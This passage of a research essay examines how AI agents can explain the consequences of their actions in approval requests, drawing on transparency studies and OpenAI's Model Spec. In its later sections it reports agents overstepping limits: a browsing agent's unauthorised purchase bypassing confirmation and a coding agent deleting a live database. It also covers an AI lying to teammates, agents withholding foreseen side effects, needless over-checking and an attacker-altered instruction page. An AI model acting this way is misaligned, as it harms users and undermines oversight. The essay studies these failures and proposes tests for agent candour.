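### General confidence and specific doubts

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw how confident the agent was. They knew that "highly confident" meant it was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. These labels were accurate, but on average they did not improve decisions.

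People used the labels. When the agent was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74 per cent of its bad advice, compared with 64 per cent when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of its good advice (87 per cent, compared with 91), took longer and found the work harder. The label made them more suspicious of all the agent's advice in those missions, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

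The label was of limited use because the agent's advice was right 60 per cent of the time even when its confidence was low. With two vehicles to choose from, picking the other one would have been right only 40 per cent of the time. Low confidence was therefore at most a reason to check the map, and never a sufficient reason to override the agent. In a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, the agent was right only 25 per cent of the time when its confidence was low. Many pilots did the opposite of what it advised in those cases, which worked on average but failed whenever the low-confidence advice was right.

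Mercado's agent expressed a different kind of uncertainty. It identified a specific unknown, such as the effect of the fog, which people could compare with their own information. Similarly, a supervisor who is told "I am not sure the roof will hold" knows what to check, which "I am 60 per cent confident" doesn't indicate. This difference may be why uncertainty helped people reject bad advice in Mercado's experiment but not in the later one. However, the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the source of the agent's mistakes, and nobody has compared the two kinds of uncertainty in a single study of this sort.

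People may dislike statements of uncertainty even when they benefit from them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another display for managing unmanned vehicles, found that performance improved when the display included uncertainty, but usability seemed to decrease. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) also warn that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and usability. A designer who relies on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove information that helps people catch mistakes.

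The wording of a prediction also affects how people judge it. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change looks large when expressed as odds, from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1. Either way, the chance of failure falls from one in 20 to one in 100. People also tend to take greater risks when they see a choice in terms of losses rather than gains. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than failure. This advice is questionable for a robot that reports moral risks, because a supervisor who reads that the exit will probably stay clear may not think about what happens if it doesn't. Giving both figures would at least avoid choosing a frame for her.

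### Workload and expertise

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of 17 experiments published up to January 2021. Transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness, although several of the nine studies that measured awareness found no effect. Only two studies found a higher workload. In one, the evidence was that people looked at the display for longer, and in the other, people reported more physical effort, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read.

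Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as evidence that transparency can improve decisions without adding to people's workload. But most of these displays used graphs, icons or short phrases, and people often had little else to do. The health professionals who ignored explanations during simulated triage were under more pressure.

In all 17 experiments in the review, each fuller display also contained everything in the simpler ones. None of them therefore tested the suggestion that an agent's plan and forecast might be enough without its reasons. This is the most important test for consequential explanations, especially in emergencies, when people may have time to read the forecast or the reasons but not both.

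Twelve of the 17 studies also used people without expertise in the task. An important exception is *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021), which tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in three experiments. In the first two, the displays showed what automation was doing to individual components, and operators responded faster and found the work less demanding. In the third, an agent ran the startup procedure for the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. The benefits disappeared, and according to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked less information. The third experiment is the most like supervising a robot in a burning building, because the agent did the job and people had to watch it.

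Some results for experts are less discouraging. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested a system for avoiding collisions at sea with 34 ship's navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload.

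Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much information to see, a possible way to avoid overloading them, made their decisions no more accurate than a fixed display did. Choosing well requires knowing when the agent is likely to be wrong, which the additional information was supposed to help people judge.

### Explaining disobedience and deception

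An agent on a team also has to decide when to explain itself. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) asked 156 people online to judge scenarios in which a human or AI teammate did something questionable. Explanations increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in an AI that had lied.

If the supervisor orders a robot to evacuate the victim and it extinguishes the fire instead, she will want to know what it thought would happen if it obeyed. A consequential explanation can show her that the robot shared her aim but expected a different result from her order. Explaining a lie, however, reduces trust, perhaps because it makes clear that the agent meant to deceive. That loss may well be appropriate, since she now has to doubt the agent's other forecasts. But the study measured trust in imagined situations, so it can't show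 whether people would rely on such an agent to the right degree.

### Announcements that the agent doesn't keep to

Forecasts are also less useful if the agent changes its plan. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied such an agent in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. The agent chose a subtask, such as fetching an onion, then carried it out. It announced the subtask to some of the 38 participants, either in writing or aloud, while a control group received no announcements.

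In a pilot, the agent announced its choice at every step of the game, which overwhelmed people, so the researchers limited how often it spoke. In the experiment, it spoke mainly when the person was in its way, or when it was about to do something essential, had travelled a long way, or changed subtask. It also waited at least six seconds between announcements.

The announcements did not improve performance. The groups that received them averaged 114 points and the control group averaged 125, but the difference was not significant. The researchers note that the groups with announcements seemed to improve faster over the four sessions, but the published averages imply that they were catching up, starting about 18 points behind the control group and ending about 4 behind. They may have needed time to get used to the announcements, or the groups may have differed by chance. Workload did not differ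 significantly either. The study was too small to detect moderate effects on performance.

The clearest effect was on people's bond with the agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who heard the announcements rated it at 3.23, compared with 4.26 for those who read them and 4.65 for the control group. Only ten people heard the announcements, but the difference was still significant after correction for testing many measures. The written messages may have done less harm partly because people missed them. One participant noticed them only in the last session.

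Fernandes and Sardinha think that a spoken announcement sounds like a commitment, which this agent could not make because it chose its subtask again at every step of the game. An announcement could therefore become false a moment after the agent made it. One participant who read the messages noticed that, in the last two sessions, the agent often announced one task and then did another. The researchers also concluded that people wanted to know what the agent would do after its current subtask, so that they could divide the work.

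A longer forecast might meet that need. Fernandes and Sardinha mention another experiment with the same game, by Wang and others, in which a separate program improved coordination by predicting and displaying the agent's next moves. They also discuss a Minecraft study by Paleja and others, in which simple status messages helped novices but explanations made experts perform worse, presumably by interrupting what they already did well. A fire officer is more like the experts than the novices, so she may benefit more from an occasional warning about something unexpected than from a running commentary.

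If the robot dropped its plan after giving such a warning, it would have to tell her early enough for her to decide again.

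## Consequences in the approval requests of present-day software agents

A software agent may ask its user for dozens of decisions in a working day, while a firefighting robot might ask its supervisor for only a handful during a fire. Such an agent is a language model that can write text, run commands, edit files, browse websites and send messages. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as OpenAI (2025) points out in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. An agent can ask for approval before such an action, but the user may learn only the action's name and not what it will lead to.

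### One deletion, requested in three ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on her team's shared drive, and the agent picks a folder to delete. These invented examples show how it could word its request for approval.

| Request | What the agent tells the user |
|---|---|
| Bare command | Run `rm -r /shared/survey-2024`? |
| With the agent's reason | I want to delete the folder survey-2024. You asked me to free up space, and nobody has changed anything in it for a year. |
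| With the consequences | Deleting survey-2024 will free 40 GB and remove 312 files. I found no other copy of 14 of them. Priya's monthly report reads data from this folder and will stop working. The drive has no backup, so neither of us can undo this. If I move the folder to the archive instead, the report will still stop working, but you can restore everything. |

A programmer can tell that the bare command deletes a folder and everything in it, but not what the folder contains. Someone who doesn't read commands learns even less. The reason shows that the agent understood the instruction but made a poor assumption, since Priya's report can use files that nobody has changed. Only in the third request can the user see what the team will lose, who else the deletion affects and whether anyone can undo it. However, that request leaves out why the agent chose this folder, so the user can't guess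 which folder the agent will choose next.

The agent has to find out each of these consequences separately. It can count the files, look for copies on other drives, search the team's programs for the folder's name and check the backup settings. The file count is almost certainly right. The search is less reliable, because it covers only programs the agent can open, and a colleague may have a spreadsheet on her laptop that uses the same data. If the agent finds nothing, it can accurately report "I found nothing that uses this folder in the projects I can read", but not "Nobody uses this folder". The user then knows where she still needs to ask.

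### Previews, plans and warnings

Many agents also show a preview, such as the lines of code they want to remove next to the lines they want to add. For a deletion, the preview would be a list of files. OpenAI similarly recommends a dry run before irreversible steps, which simulates the action. Previews are usually accurate about the immediate change but don't show its consequences. The list of 312 files would not mention Priya's report, and a one-line change to a login setting looks trivial even if it will lock out every customer.

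An agent can also present a plan and ask for approval once. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists the flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, the transfers, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether the plan is right. The user learns what the agent will buy and how much it may spend, but not whether she could cancel the bookings, which she would want to know if her meetings might move.

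In another example, the user has switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically, so the agent edits the program immediately and explains the changes afterwards. That is reasonable in a code editor, where people can easily undo an edit, but the same setting would be much riskier for an agent that sends messages to customers.

Warnings come closest to consequential explanations. When a user asks an agent to unsubscribe her from newsletters and delete old promotional emails, OpenAI's model answer warns that this "could be hard to undo if I make a mistake". The agent offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The warning is vague because it omits what she might lose, such as a ticket that her inbox has filed under promotions. The offer to archive probably helps her more than a better warning would, since she no longer has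 to predict whether she will miss anything. Software agents often have a reversible option like this, unlike the robot in the burning office, which can't undo the effects of leaving a victim waiting.

A warning can also concern the user's own instruction. In another example, the user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on her company's internal website, not knowing that an attacker has altered them. The agent warns her that following them would disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access, and asks her to confirm. She had approved the instructions without knowing their consequences, much as a team leader in Zhang's experiment ranked victims' characteristics without foreseeing the rescues that would result.

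### What developers ask of their models

In OpenAI's 2025 rules, side effects include sending emails, deleting files, spending money, passing on sensitive data, expanding permissions and delegating work to another agent. The model should minimize these effects and avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting harm that the user may not have intended to allow. It should also prefer actions it can reverse itself to those the user would have to reverse.

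OpenAI replaced these rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take "more consequential actions" and need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes "accounting for the foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions, and honesty includes being truthful about its uncertainty. A model could account for consequences without mentioning them, so the requirement to minimise harm doesn't by itself require an explanation.

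Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and quotes another new passage that is more direct. Under this passage, the model should consider how a user would react if she learned of "overlooked consequences" or took more time to think. For instance, she may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this "when appropriate", but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This amounts to a rule in favour of consequential explanations, although the model has to judge when one is appropriate.

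The new version also makes the rule on controlling and communicating side effects easier to override. In 2025 it was a "root" rule, which neither users nor the developers who build products on the models could override. It is now a user-level rule, which they can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he adds that, according to the AI model Opus, it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. If a user switches the warnings off, other people may bear the consequences, such as Priya, who has no say in whether her colleague is warned about broken reports.

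A related rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Without this rule, a model that mistook a working drive for a simulation might delete a folder without asking. The update also adds a section on human oversight. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it, the model should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

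Such documents describe what developers want, which may differ from what their agents do. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the company's final authority on how its model Claude should behave, similarly warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The older email example has the same weakness, because archiving emails costs almost nothing. The choice would be harder if the archive were expensive and the drive nearly full, because the agent would have to decide how much of the user's time and money to spend guarding against an unlikely loss.

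### When approval becomes a habit

OpenAI considers it impractical for an agent to ask before every step, and warns that repeated questions about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI therefore expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI gives no figures to support the warning about habit, but it is plausible, since health professionals in the triage study hardly read the explanations when they were busy.

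A simple calculation shows when a request is worth making. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake, *d* the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked, *L* the loss if she doesn't, and *c* the cost of her attention. Ignoring good actions that she wrongly refuses, the expected benefit of asking is

*pdL* − *c*.

Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's deletions are mistakes, each mistake destroys five hours of work, and each approval request takes a minute to read. If the user notices half of the mistakes, asking saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 − 1 = 2 minutes per request on average. If she has got used to clicking "yes" and notices only one in ten, asking loses 0.4 minutes. For temporary files that take ten minutes to recreate, asking loses time even if she notices every mistake.

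Stating consequences could raise *d*, the chance of noticing a mistake, but it also raises *c*, the time spent reading. If the longer request takes two minutes to read instead of one, *d* has to rise by about 17 percentage points to make up for the extra minute. That seems achievable when the agent mentions a colleague's broken report, but unlikely when it adds a paragraph of standard warnings to every request.

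In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models deciding whether to check a partner's work. A check has no value if none of its possible results would change the next decision. By that standard, an approval request is worthless if the user would accept it regardless of its contents, and it still takes up her time.

The researchers tested seven models, and several checked too much. Checking cost more than it was worth in 32 scenarios, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still checked in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks would have been useless even if they had been free. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of 324 scenarios. The researchers gave the models the relevant probabilities and costs, which an agent about to delete a folder would have to estimate,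 and no human users took part. The results therefore show that a model can weigh consequences well once it knows them. A model that checks too much might also ask users unnecessary questions.

Approval rates measure careful review as poorly as Anna's and Bram's override rates measured their judgment, and even more poorly when mistakes are rare. If 2 of 100 requests are mistakes, a user who refuses only those two approves 98 per cent, while a user who approves every request without reading it approves 100 per cent.

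An approval request also has to appear before the agent acts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's browsing agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation, and that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. A better-worded approval request would not have prevented either incident. The software around a model can prevent some such failures by blocking an action until the user has approved it.

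OpenAI proposes recording an agent's permissions in a form that software can enforce, with fields for the tools the agent may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. Software enforcing these limits can block a $5,000 purchase, but it can't detect that a cheap action will ruin a colleague's report. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, lists seven practices for keeping agents safe, including limiting their actions, having them request approval, monitoring them automatically and making sure that people can interrupt them.

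### An agent in the team chat

Many consequences of a software agent's work fall on people who never see an approval request. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. The teams had let an agent called Team Agent into their chats and shared documents, where it could file bug reports, schedule meetings and write documents, on request or on its own initiative. It responded more than 11,000 times over five months, in more than 20 teams.

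Several of the actions that caused problems looked harmless in themselves. The agent left many comments in a document, many of which reported differences between versions as errors. The notifications distracted many developers from their work the next morning. The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bug reports. When someone asked about a poster's progress, it shared a link to the poster before the creator wanted anyone to see it.

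A preview would have shown each of these actions accurately, but they were harmful because of who would be notified and because the creator wanted to finish the poster first. An agent would have to report these consequences, and it may be bad at predicting them. One participant said that agents that are great at debugging "will still get all the social norms wrong". Users who find an agent right about files may therefore trust it too much when it says that a message won't bother anyone.

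An action may also affect someone other than the person who approved it. Team Agent could start private conversations only with people on a list that a team administrator had set up. One participant still complained about the private messages and didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. The user in the deletion example is in a similar position to the administrator. She can accept the loss of her own files, but she should probably ask Priya before accepting the loss of the report.

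Other consequences build up over time. Another participant noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and stopped responding. No sensible approval request for a single reaction would mention this. As with the research leader whose agent declined too many students' meetings, the useful forecast would describe the consequences of the agent's general rule for when to react.

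Participants also wanted to know what their own instructions would change. One told the agent to stop responding so much. The agent agreed, but the participant didn't know where in its memory it had stored the change. A short statement such as "From now on I will answer only when someone tags me, and only in this channel" would have shown what the agent had understood.

Without such information, oversight can take a lot of work. One participant had to watch the agent's "every action at the moment". Another team treated the agent like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chats, where members could correct mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend extending an agent's freedom gradually as it proves reliable. They also recommend clear markers on its actions and an easy way to undo them, because the company's shared tools didn't let people easily isolate, check or reverse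 its edits. Even so, reversing the edit would only remove the comments from the document, and the developers would still have lost their morning.

The interviews can't show how common these problems were, because the researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative attitudes. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, although separate researchers ran and analysed the interviews. The study provides evidence about oversight in general, but it did not compare different kinds of request, so it doesn't test whether stating consequences would have helped.

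### Measuring whether forecasts are right

Rabanser and colleagues offer measures that researchers could adapt to forecasts of side effects. One is a calibration score, which compares an agent's stated confidence with how often it succeeds. The researchers sort *N* tasks into groups by stated confidence and calculate

*P* = 1 − Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) |*y*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in a group, *y*ᵦ the share that succeeded and *c*ᵦ the average confidence. A score of 1 is perfect.

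A well-calibrated agent can still be of little help. Suppose two agents each make 100 deletions, 90 of which can be undone, and tell the user the probability that she can undo each one.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance for the 90 that can be undone | 90% | 99% |
| Stated chance for the 10 that can't | 90% | 10% |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Brier-based score | 0.91 | 0.999 |

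Agent A has a perfect calibration score because 90 per cent of its deletions can be undone, but the user can't tell which 10 per cent to refuse. Agent B is slightly worse calibrated but far more useful. The Brier-based score captures this because it is 1 minus the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of how predictable an agent is.

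They apply these measures to an agent's confidence that it will complete its task, not to the side effects of its actions. The agent on the shared drive could be fully and rightly confident that it will free up 40 GB without knowing that doing so will break Priya's report.

A separate safety score does cover harm. It is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, which ranges from 0.25 for slight harm to 1 for severe harm. An agent that causes slight harm in 4 per cent of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that causes severe harm in 1 per cent. Most users would presumably prefer the first agent, so a test of forecasts should report separately how often an agent fails to predict severe harm. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters.

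In tests of 15 models on two sets of tasks, recent gains in capability over 24 months brought only small gains in reliability. This is a reason not to assume that a more capable agent forecasts side effects more reliably, although newer models may do better.

### Whether agents report what they know

An agent may also leave out a side effect that it has predicted, and users would find this hard to notice. Some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden text before they answer, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary of it. Users therefore can't check whether the listed consequences were part of the reasoning behind the action or were written only for the request. They also can't see which consequences the model predicted but left out.

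Researchers could test an agent's candour by planting evidence of a side effect where the agent can find it, such as a file showing that a colleague's report depends on the folder. If the agent's log shows that it opened the file but its request doesn't mention the report, the agent left out information it had. If it never opened the file, it should have searched more thoroughly or said that it hadn't looked.

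Neither the interviews nor the reliability measures directly test whether stated consequences help users catch mistakes. Such a test would give three groups the same requests, some of them for harmful actions. One group would see only the commands, another would also see reasons, and the third would see consequences instead of reasons. The researchers would count the harmful actions each group stopped and the good ones it refused, and measure how long it took. Some of the good actions should have consequences that sound alarming but do no harm, because otherwise a user who refuses anything alarming would appear to be reading carefully.
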